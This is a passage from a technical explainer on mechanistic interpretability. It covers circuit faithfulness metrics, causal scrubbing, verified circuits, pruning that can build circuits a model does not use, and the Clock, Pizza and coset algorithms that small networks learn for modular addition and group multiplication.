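The last column matters as much as the first. With 100 test prompts, a loss of one point can come from a single prompt, so many of these mistakes were choices between nearly equal circuits. EAP-IG's circuits for IOI, for instance, agreed with the model 98% of the time on average. The larger losses came mostly from zero ablation and from the artificial swaps. Switching to another score did not remove the problem. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits, the worse circuit scored better on all three of KL divergence, logit difference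 and probability difference.

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. The parts of a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the model. Ablation replaces those signals with inputs the parts might never otherwise receive, and one circuit may perform better on them than another for reasons unrelated to how the model works.

To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the mistake appeared on both sets of prompts and lost at least half a point of Q. They then restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits without changing the circuits themselves. In 96 of the 100 cases, a partial restoration reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough, and these were typically the signals reaching a single part.

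This is good evidence that the replaced signals can determine which circuit scores better. It is less clear how often they do, because the 100 cases were not a random sample and each allowed up to 50 attempts. Restored signals can also give a circuit information it could not have computed, so Geng and colleagues do not propose restoration as a new score.

Q also comes from circuits running with resampled activations, so it is subject to the same kind of distortion. On a task of completing Python documentation, the published circuit agreed with the full model on only 34% of prompts by this measure. Geng and colleagues accept that a circuit could match the model's answers without using its mechanism. Their experiments show that faithfulness scores are unreliable guides to behaviour, but do not establish which of the circuits, if either, the model uses.

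### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far check which parts are in the circuit, but not the description of what each part does. In 2022 the AI safety group Redwood Research proposed *Causal Scrubbing*, a stricter test that covers both. An explanation implies which activations a researcher could swap without changing the model's behaviour, and the test makes all those swaps at once.

Suppose an explanation of the bracket neuron from the first section states that channel 3 represents whether the open bracket is round, and that nothing else matters. The test then works as follows:

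1. The researchers write the explanation as a small graph and match each of its nodes to a part of the model.
2. Starting from the output, they replace each activation that the explanation treats as important with its value on another prompt where the explanation gives the same result. Channel 3 on a round-bracket prompt could get its value from any other round-bracket prompt.
3. They replace everything that the explanation treats as unimportant with values from a randomly chosen prompt.
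4. They repeat this for the inputs to each important part, choosing new prompts each time, until they reach the model's input.
5. They measure how much of the original performance is left.

If channel 3 actually responded to function calls, which often come with round brackets, some of the swaps in step 2 would make the answer wrong. An ordinary sufficiency test would miss this misreading of channel 3 because it leaves the channel untouched.

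Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. Two partial explanations of the mechanism preserved 88% and 84% of the model's performance, and the combined explanation preserved 72%. A more specific explanation permits more swaps, so it has more chances to fail. In this case, one output could combine activations from 51 different inputs.

For induction heads, the simple two-head account preserved only 35% of the performance on selected web text. This rose to 86% after the researchers let the induction head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and added further paths for information. The textbook description captures a real part of the mechanism but leaves out details that much of the model's performance on natural text depends on.

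Passing the test is still no proof. In the three-unit network, consider the mistaken explanation that v₁ carries the answer and the other two units are unimportant. The algorithm takes all the unimportant inputs to a given part from the same random prompt, x′. The output becomes

x − x′ + x′ = x

so the explanation passes perfectly on inputs from 0 to 1. Causal scrubbing cannot tell two features apart if they always coincide in the data. It can also be too generous to an explanation that leaves out a part that works against the behaviour, such as the negative name movers, because scrambling that part may improve the score.

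Few researchers have adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, still considers it by far the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. Shlegeris attributes the lack of uptake partly to the work involved and partly to results that make explanations look as bad as Shlegeris thinks they are. The experience contributed to Redwood Research's decision to stop working on interpretability. One author also later admitted to being "pretty confused" about how to interpret the percentages.

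Gao and colleagues consider some version of causal scrubbing necessary for full confidence in a circuit, and acknowledge that theirs fall short in two ways:

- Activations that the explanation treats as equivalent should be interchangeable. This holds for some of their tasks, but in others the exact strength of an activation matters.
- Any part outside the circuit should be replaceable with its value on any text from the training data. The team only replaced such parts with their averages. Early experiments suggested that resampling would be much harder to pass.

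They argue that mean ablation is nevertheless a reasonable substitute. Unusual activations outside the circuit matter only if the circuit depends on them, in which case they should hurt performance much more often than they help. Mean ablation would then tend to make circuits look worse than they are. It also removes variation that the model might need. They partly checked for this with the necessity test, which their circuits passed. They also prefer mean ablation to patching between paired prompts, because patching misses whatever the two prompts share.

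The argument is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance but less convincing for one found by search. Pruning tries a huge number of combinations and keeps those that do well under mean ablation, so even if distortion rarely helps a circuit, the search may find the exceptions. The necessity test would not always expose such a circuit, since v₁ alone passes that test in the three-unit network.

### Proving that a circuit matches

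All these scores come from a finite set of prompts and replacement values. Hadad and colleagues instead prove two kinds of statement about a circuit using neural network verification, a family of methods for proving that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a continuous region.

The first is input robustness. The researchers fix the activations outside the circuit at constant values and prove that

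‖circuit(z) − model(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every input z within a chosen distance of the test inputs. Here δ is the largest difference they are willing to accept. The second is patching robustness. The input stays fixed, and the outputs must stay within δ of each other whichever activations the rest of the network supplies, as long as some input in a chosen region could produce them. This replaces resampling from a handful of prompts with a guarantee for every possible donor in the region.

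Verification programs normally analyse one network, so the researchers join a copy of the circuit and the full model into a single larger network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. A circuit search can use this proof instead of a score, removing a part only if the guarantee still holds for the smaller circuit.

In experiments on image-recognition models, circuits found in this way had much stronger robustness guarantees than those found by ordinary sampling. Some sampled circuits stopped matching the model after extremely small changes to the input. But each proof requires far more work than running a model on a few prompts, and the experiments used standard test models from verification research instead of language models. A region of nearby inputs is also harder to define for text than for images, where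 every pixel can change by a small amount.

A proof also applies only to the region the researchers choose. A verifier could prove that v₁ matches the three-unit network exactly for every input from 0 to 1. If the region started at −0.1 instead, the largest error would be 0.1, and the proof would fail for any δ below 0.1.

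## Circuits that pruning builds instead of finding

Pruning a model for a task means searching through subnetworks for a small one with a low task loss. A good result has two possible explanations, because the search may have found a mechanism that the model uses or put one together from parts that happened to be available. The worry about the second possibility can be set out as an argument:

1. Pruning searches a huge space. A model with 10,000 nodes has more than 10⁸⁷ different subsets of 30 nodes.
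2. Such a search can succeed even when the model has no mechanism for the task.
3. A low loss in a small circuit therefore does not show that the model uses that circuit.

The first premise is simple arithmetic, so the argument depends on the second.

### Masks on random networks

The older evidence for the second premise comes from networks whose weights were never trained. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) gave small image classifiers random, frozen weights and trained only a mask that keeps some weights and deletes others. An unmasked, untrained network gets about 10% on a ten-class task. With learned masks, accuracy reached 95.3% on handwritten digits and 65.4% on small colour photographs. Scaling up the surviving weights to make up for the deleted ones raised these figures to 97.8% and 76.3%. Ordinary training of the same two networks gave 97.7% and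 78.3%.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, got a similar result on ImageNet, a much harder test with 1,000 classes of photograph. They kept the best 30% of the weights in a large network with random weights. This subnetwork had 20.6 million weights and matched the 73.3% accuracy of a trained network with 21.8 million.

They explain why good subnetworks should exist with a rough calculation. If each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being good enough, and there are S subnetworks, the probability that none is good enough is

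(1 − q)^S

With q at one in a billion and S at ten billion, this is about 0.005%. The formula treats subnetworks as independent, but they share weights, so it is only a guide to intuition. The experiments still fit it fairly well. Accuracy was highest when the mask kept 30% to 70% of the weights, roughly where the number of possible subnetworks peaks.

The lottery ticket hypothesis, which is easily confused with these results, is that a random network contains small subnetworks that train well on their own. To find one, researchers train the whole network, delete its smallest weights, return the others to their starting values and train again. The subnetwork's weights are still learned, whereas Zhou and Ramanujan and their colleagues never trained any weights, so any ability their networks gained came from the choice of which weights to delete.

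The random networks show how powerful a mask can be, but they are only loosely comparable to the circuits of Gao and colleagues, because a mask over millions of separate weights has far more freedom than a choice of a dozen nodes. We would need a direct test to learn whether pruning can also produce a false circuit that small.

### Four tests of pruned circuits

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) ran such tests on the small two-layer transformers described earlier, which were trained on stories. The pruning method closely followed OpenAI's but set discarded nodes to zero.

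The first test used a nonsense version of the pronoun task. Drori changed the correct continuation from "he" to "is" after a man's name and from "she" to "when" after a woman's, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". A model would not learn this from ordinary English, but pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the target word a probability of around 95% over the whole vocabulary.

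Pruning probably built the nonsense circuit partly from information the model already had. The model has to distinguish men's names from women's to choose pronouns, so pruning may only have had to connect that information to two arbitrary words. This is still a serious failure, because a reader of the circuit would conclude that the model has a rule it does not have.

In the second test, Drori compared a circuit for the ordinary pronoun task with the full model. All the attention nodes in the circuit belong to one head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit leaves out this selective attention because it contains none of the head's query or key nodes. Every token therefore gets the same score, and the head averages its values over the text. The circuit still works because the head's value nodes are strongly active on names and barely active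 on anything else. If the value is 3 on the name and 0 on five other tokens, the average is 0.5, which still carries the name's gender.

The third test compared what individual nodes do before and after pruning. Drori describes three that changed:

| Task | Node's activation in the circuit | Node's activation in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing "him" or "her" | Negative on women's names | Positive on men's names |
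| Choosing "him" or "her" | At the last token, depends on the gender of the first name | At the last token, does not depend on the first name |
| Full stop or question mark | Negative on questions, near zero elsewhere | Does not separate questions from statements |

The change in the first row is the mildest, since the node distinguishes men's names from women's in both models. A researcher who labelled the other two nodes by watching the pruned model would describe functions that they do not have in the full model.

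The last test used prompts that differed slightly from the pruning prompts. For the simplified indirect object task, Drori pruned only on prompts where the two names had different genders, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Two rules work equally well on such prompts. The first picks the pronoun that matches the first name, and the second picks the opposite of the pronoun that matches the second name. The rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. After "when mia went to the shop, rita urged", the first rule gives "her" and the second gives "him".

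The full model was right 89% of the time on prompts with different genders and 81% of the time on prompts with the same gender, so it cannot mainly be using the second rule. Drori pruned the model 100 times, varying the starting masks and the order of the data, and kept the 77 runs that reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, as the second rule would. The runs are not fully independent, because they all used settings from a single tuning search.

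Drori also ranked nodes by how much the full model's loss rose when each was ablated. Every circuit examined was missing many of the top 20 nodes in this ranking. This result is harder to interpret because many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and may only keep the model's activations in their normal range, much as a constant would. Drori was not convinced that a circuit should include them.

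### Two ways to get a false circuit

One possible cause is the normalisation step that rescales the residual stream. Suppose that, just before the last normalisation, the full model's channels have a typical size of 10, and 20 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction that favours "she". Together they add 2, which becomes 2 / 10 = 0.2 after rescaling. A circuit that keeps only two of these nodes adds 0.2 before rescaling, a tenth of the original signal. But if removing everything else shrinks the typical size to 0.5, rescaling gives 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, which is twice the effect in the full model.

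Drori confirmed that the stream entering the last normalisation was smaller in pruned models. To remove the effect, Drori froze the scaling factors, so the pruned model had to use those the full model computed on the same text. In the example, the circuit's signal would then be 0.2 / 10 = 0.02. Circuits with frozen scaling needed many more nodes to reach the same loss, which suggests that amplification had been helping the smaller circuits.

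Freezing did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. It improved their performance on same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 channels but, to Drori's surprise, made them worse in a smaller model with 1,024 channels. Luck in the choice of pruning settings might explain the difference. Drori still thinks freezing is right in principle, but not a complete solution.

The scale and shift that the OpenAI method fits to a circuit's final logits could also amplify a weak signal, even with the normalisation frozen.

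The second way to get a false circuit is through cancellation, as between two of the units in the previous section's three-unit network. Cancellation can happen in many more ways in a large model. A commenter on Drori's post reported seeing similar problems with a related method they work on, and argued that in a big enough network, a search can get almost any result with very few nodes by choosing what to ablate so that the errors cancel.

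### How far the criticism reaches

The nonsense task needed about 30 nodes and the real one about 10. If pruning could build any circuit equally easily, the two sizes should have been similar. Circuit size therefore carries some information about what the model has learned, but it is hard to interpret without a comparison. A 10-node circuit is impressive when a nonsense task in the same model needs 30 nodes, but would be much less so if the nonsense task needed only 12. Cao and colleagues used a similar control when they repeated their search on a BERT with randomly reset layers.

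Drori's results may also exaggerate the problem in OpenAI's circuits, which were produced using mean ablation. Drori accepts in hindsight that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though much larger ones. Geng and colleagues' finding that zero ablation makes faithfulness scores much less reliable also supports this possibility. But even with mean ablation, a circuit could still leave out the search for the name, because a head whose queries and keys are all frozen at their averages also gives every token the same score.

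All four tests used Drori's own models, and OpenAI's circuits have some supporting evidence that Drori's lack. The bracket circuit correctly predicted two kinds of mistake in the full model, and the quote channel in the string circuit behaved as described on ordinary training data. Both checks used the unpruned network, so an artefact of pruning would be unlikely to pass them. But this evidence covers circuits for only a few of the 20 tasks, and the 16-fold reduction in circuit size is an average over all 20.

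Drori takes the results as evidence that the pruning algorithm is flawed, not as a case against training with sparse weights. The experiments in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* support this distinction. They did not prune for a task, and the weights of Drori's sparse model were still easier to describe than those of the dense one. The claim that sparse models have smaller circuits is less secure, because it depends on pruning. Drori proposes choosing a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning algorithm to satisfy it, and then checking whether the claim still holds.

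### Ablating random and adversarial subsets

One proposed remedy is to remove the parts outside the circuit in different combinations, instead of always removing them all at once. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), a paper on splitting a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, sets out this stricter condition. If a network does not use certain components on an input, removing any combination of them, partly or wholly, should leave the output the same.

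The paper illustrates the danger with a fake explanation. Someone could train a set of unrelated specialist networks, one for each task, and present them as components of the model. They would then add one more component, equal to the model's weights minus the sum of the specialists, so that all the components add up to the model's weights. Each specialist performs its task when everything else is removed, but none has anything to do with how the model works. This explanation fails the stricter condition because the specialists interfere with one another when only some of them are removed.

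Stochastic ablation chooses what to remove at random, while adversarial ablation uses an optimiser to look for the choice that does the most damage. For example, suppose a circuit adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of the right answer. Outside the circuit, ten parts add 1 each and ten subtract 1 each.

| Parts running outside the circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| All 20 | +1 |
| None | +1 |
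| Only the ten that subtract | −9 |

Ordinary pruning compares only the first two rows, which show no problem. Switching each part outside the circuit on or off at random gives the wrong answer in about a quarter of combinations, but only about one in a million is as bad as the last row. An adversary searches directly for combinations that bad. It can also restore parts that make the residual stream large, so a circuit can no longer rely on normalisation to amplify a weak signal.

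Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tested this on a dense four-layer transformer with 67 million weights. They split its weight matrices into about 10,000 working parts, each of which reads one pattern from the activations and writes another. When pruning, they multiply each part by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where g is 1 for a part the circuit keeps and 0 for one it discards, with values in between allowed. The number r lies between 0 and 1 and comes either from chance or from the adversary. A kept part therefore always runs at full strength, while a discarded one can run at any strength.

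After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. The researchers pruned it for this one prediction, once in the ordinary way and once against both random and adversarial ablation:

| | Ordinary pruning | Random and adversarial pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Parts kept | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her", all other parts removed | 89.5% | 100.0% |
| Probability of "her", random ablation | 96.9% | 99.9% |
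| Probability of "her", adversarial ablation | Under 0.05% | 44.3% |

Pruning against random ablation alone kept 14 parts, and that circuit also fell below 0.05% under the adversary, so random ablation was evidently too mild a test here.

The six-part circuit was incomplete, but it was not an artifact of pruning. Its parts match the most influential ones in the larger circuit almost exactly. Four carry the gender of "princess" to the next position, and two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. The small circuit lacks whatever holds back the model's other pathways, which would predict different words.

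A second example compares the two kinds of ablation with the full model's behaviour. After "< u , v", the full model gives the closing angle bracket a probability of 54.7%. Removing a group of five parts in the second attention layer cuts this to 1.5%, so the model depends on them. Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the same group from a circuit of 158 parts. When they also removed everything outside the circuit, the probability stayed at about 100%, as if the group did nothing. Under adversarial ablation, it fell to 2.1%, close to the result in the full model.

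They believe the same problem affects a large share of published circuits, since so many come from masks without an adversary, but their examples don't establish how large. A circuit for a single prompt only has to favour one word, whereas Gao and colleagues' circuits must choose correctly between two answers across many prompts, which gives pruning less freedom to build a circuit instead of finding one.

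An adversary can also be too strict. A model may contain thousands of mechanisms that are idle on a given input but still add a little noise. If 10,000 of them each contribute 0.01 with a random sign, the total is typically around 1. An adversary that removes all the negative ones leaves a total of about 50 and changes the answer, even though the idle mechanisms play almost no part in it. The researchers make the adversary use the same choice for a whole batch of texts when they evaluate the whole decomposition, so that it cannot exploit noise specific to one text. This restriction does not help with a circuit pruned on a single prompt, where only the small number of optimisation steps limits the adversary.

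On general text, the KL divergence between the decomposed model and the original rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search to 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how resistant an explanation needs to be to such a search. They suggest requiring it to hold up under the ablations a researcher might realistically want to make, for example to remove a model's knowledge of biology.

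Circuits pruned to pass the stricter test lose much of the simplicity that made circuits attractive. The researchers did not try to understand all 150 parts of the circuit behind the single word "her", and even that circuit did not fully withstand the adversary. The experiment used a dense model, so it does not show whether weight-sparse models would still have smaller circuits than dense ones when pruned this way.

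## From a circuit to an algorithm: modular addition and group multiplication

Researchers can identify exactly the right parts of a circuit without knowing what those parts compute. The description of OpenAI's bracket circuit led to good predictions because it included a procedure, averaging, as well as a list of parts. The fullest accounts of this kind come from studies of tiny dense networks that each learn one mathematical task. These tasks are exactly defined and have so few possible inputs that researchers can test an explanation on every one. Even so, researchers have disagreed about which algorithms the networks use.

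### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. For example, if p is 7, then 3 + 5 gives 1.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to do modular addition with p = 113. The model reads a, b and an equals sign, and answers at the equals sign. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon memorised these but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get the other pairs right, a delayed jump called grokking.

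The trained model places the numbers around several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and because full turns make no difference, the remainder takes care of itself. For each frequency, the model works as follows:

1. The embedding table supplies the cosine and sine of wa and wb.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
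   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights turn these into
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The logit of c is a weighted sum of the last expression over all the frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

The case p = 7, a = 3, b = 5 is small enough to work by hand. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart, so 3 sits at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1 degrees. Their cosines are −0.901 and −0.223, and their sines are 0.434 and −0.975. Step 2 gives

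cosine: (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.62
sine: (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) ≈ 0.78

These are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, the angle for the number 1. Step 3 then gives the scores in the second column below. The next two columns show the results of the same calculation for the other two frequencies.

| Candidate answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
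| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, 1 gets the highest score, but by only 0.38. With all three, the lead is 3.5. The extra frequencies matter more when p is larger. With p = 113 and k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's score of 1. At k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves separates it from the right one. The model used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

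### The evidence for the circular algorithm

Step 2 requires multiplication, which attention can perform because a head multiplies each value by an attention weight. In two of the four heads, both the weight and the value are waves of the same frequency, so the head's output contains the required products. The other two heads mainly amplify the embeddings.

Nanda and colleagues checked the later steps in the weights and activations. The weights from the neurons to the logits consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The neurons' combined output along each pattern closely matches the cosine or sine of w(a + b). The full formula explains 95% of the variance in the logits. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula using one frequency explains at least 85% of the variance in activation, and replacing all 433 activations with their formulas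 raised the loss by only 3%.

Ablation supported the same conclusion. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, but keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. Blocking the ten patterns instead raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the model would get by giving every answer the same probability.

The drop in loss means the formula describes a tidier network than the real one. The difference is harmless here because the loss was already about 0.0000002 and the answers did not change.

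The researchers also used the explanation to study training with two new measures. They calculated restricted loss by keeping only the five frequencies in the logits. They calculated excluded loss on the training pairs by removing those frequencies, to see how much the model still relied on memorization.

- Up to epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the model memorised its training pairs.
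- Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The circular method was taking over without any visible effect on accuracy.
- Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the model shed what it had memorised, and test loss suddenly fell.

The sudden jump in accuracy therefore followed a gradual change inside the model that ordinary scores had not shown. Detecting this change was a useful result of the mechanistic explanation, though the researchers could compute the measures that showed it only after identifying the frequencies in the finished model.

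Four more training runs produced the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies differed from run to run. The formulas describe the waves that the neurons output, but leave vague how ReLU produces them.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change to the network can change the algorithm it learns. They trained two one-layer transformers with p = 59. Model B had ordinary attention and used the method above, which they call the Clock. They fixed Model A's attention to weight both inputs equally. Model A also arranged the numbers in circles, but its attention could not multiply.

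Model A uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle, whose coordinates are

cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

For all pairs with the same answer, the midpoints lie on one line through the centre. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is closest to, which divides the disc into slices, hence the name Pizza. The midpoint's direction gives half the angle the network needs, so the network must double it. It can do this without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The two algorithms give these scores for an answer c:

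Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and all the scores shrink. With p = 7 and k = 1, these four pairs all have the answer 1:

| Inputs | Clock's score for 1 | Pizza's score for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
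| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 and 5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. In Model A, but not Model B, the logit of the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the inputs. When they cut Model A's embeddings down to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at certain input differences. With three circles, Model A reached 91.4% and Model B 100%. Combining circles helps because two numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

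A separate test compared the gradients of the logits with respect to the two input embeddings. The Pizza depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so a small change to either one has the same effect on the logits. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, so the two gradients usually differ. Their average similarity was 99% in Model A and 33% in Model B.

On single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in Model A's logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. If nobody had thought of the Pizza, 75% might have seemed like reasonable support for the Clock, and the circles in the embeddings would have appeared to confirm it.

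This test is consistent with Nanda and colleagues' account of their own model, since Model B resembles that model and uses the Clock. But it contradicts the assumption that similar networks would use the same algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, they saw a fairly sharp switch between the two algorithms. Stronger attention favoured the Clock, and wider models needed more of it to switch from the Pizza to the Clock. A single network can also use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. After several tries, the team found a very wide model with ordinary attention that used the Pizza.

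Neither algorithm covers every network. In the researchers' main experiments, only 34% of one-layer transformers had clearly circular embeddings, and the share fell to between 6% and 12% for models with two to four layers. These figures do not apply to ordinary transformers, because the experiments deliberately included unusual attention settings. But many networks that learned the task perfectly had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later work.

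### A common description

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For instance, 3 is the only number from 0 to 5 that is both odd and divisible by 3. A network adding with p = 6 could therefore work out the sum's remainders after division by 2 and by 3 separately, then combine them.

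A prime number such as 59 or 113 has no smaller factors to use in this way, but the networks seem to do something similar with looser groups. With p = 7, a wave of frequency 2 arranges the numbers around a circle in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. A neuron that follows this wave is positive for 3, 0 and 4, which are neighbours on the circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, and the right answer is the one that fits well at every frequency.

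This description also accounts for the small number of frequencies. If the network chooses m frequencies at random, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For p = 113, a probability of one half and δ = 0.1, this gives four frequencies, close to the three to five in Nanda and colleagues' runs. If p were ten times as large, it would give only six.

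McCracken and colleagues tested the idea on networks with one to four layers and many training settings. When they replaced the neurons with fitted waves, most networks kept their full accuracy, although the fits for deeper transformer layers also needed terms that depend directly on a + b. With p = 66, which has several factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact groups.

The unification depends on leaving out the step where the Clock and Pizza algorithms differ. Without that step, both use several sets of groups to narrow down the answer. In a more detailed description, the Clock multiplies and the Pizza takes absolute values, and they perform poorly on different inputs. Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description is.

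A network with one hidden layer and no trained embeddings learns every available frequency. Adding either another layer or trained embeddings cuts this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. A related question is how networks settle on particular frequencies. The theoretical analysis in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice to the random starting weights, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends this kind of analysis beyond ordinary modular addition. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained on its own need not settle on one frequency.

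### Two readings of the same network

Modular addition is a simple example of a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied a more complicated group, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two rearrangements means carrying out one after the other, and the order matters. Their main network had an embedding for each input, one layer of 128 ReLU neurons and 120 outputs.

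They proposed an algorithm based on representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each rearrangement, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. Rotations of a circle do this for modular addition. For five objects, the "sign" representation uses the single numbers 1 and −1, and the "standard" one uses 4 × 4 matrices. The algorithm has three steps:

1. The embeddings look up the matrices for a and b.
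2. The neurons multiply them, which gives the matrix for the combination ab.
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights multiply this by the matrix that undoes c and add up the diagonal entries of the result, a sum called the trace. The trace is largest when c is right, because c then exactly undoes ab.

The evidence resembled that for modular addition. The sign and standard representations accounted for nearly all the variation in the embeddings and 85% of the variance in the logits. Keeping only that part of the logits lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the standard representation's matrix for ab from the neurons raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55.

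Step 2 was the weak point. In the neurons linked to the standard representation, only 11% of the variance came from the matrix for ab. About 77% depended on just one input, and the remaining 12% was unexplained. Chughtai and colleagues suggested that the unexplained part was a side effect of multiplying with ReLU.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with the same design and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of 1 and −1. Instead, nearly every neuron's input took only a few distinct values, each shared by a whole family of rearrangements, called a coset. One coset, for example, contains the 24 rearrangements that move whatever is in place 1 to place 5.

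Suppose five people in five chairs change places twice. The person in chair 1 ends up in chair 5 exactly when the chair they move to in the first change is the one whose occupant moves to chair 5 in the second. A neuron can compare these two chairs by addition. It codes the first as −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 and the second with the signs reversed, so the codes add up to zero when the chairs match.

| First change moves the person to | Second change fills chair 5 from | Sum | Neuron | Partner with reversed signs |
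|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair 2 | Chair 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chair 4 | Chair 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Chair 2 | Chair 4 | −4 | 0 | 4 |

A single neuron's output does not distinguish a match from a negative sum, because ReLU turns both into zero. A second neuron has reversed signs, so at least one of the two is active whenever there is no match. That activity lowers the score of every answer that moves the person from chair 1 to chair 5. Neurons for the other combinations of chairs rule out other answers, so that only one is left. The networks also used other kinds of coset in the same way.

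### Evidence that could and could not decide

Much of the original evidence fits both accounts. In the standard representation, the trace for a candidate answer equals the number of people whom the candidate and the right answer put in the same chair, minus one. The right answer scores 5 − 1 = 4, and a candidate that matches it on two people scores 1. A network that checks chairs one at a time can therefore produce the same logits as one that multiplies matrices. Ablation also does little to distinguish the accounts, since both involve largely the same parts of the network.

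Stander and colleagues looked for places where the accounts differ. The representation account does not predict that a neuron's inputs will be constant within a coset. It also does not explain why output weights were similar among neurons for the same coset (an average correlation of 81%) but almost uncorrelated between neurons for different cosets of the same kind, even though those neurons often belonged to the same representation.

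They also intervened on 128 trained networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if the network mainly checks whether the two contributions cancel. Replacing ReLU with an absolute value lets one neuron do the work of two. This change lowered the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, an improvement the matrix account does not predict.

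Stander and colleagues concluded that they had completely reverse-engineered the network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They repeated the interventions on a network that could not be using the coset method and got results in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the results Stander and colleagues got supported it only weakly.

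### What the first accounts left out

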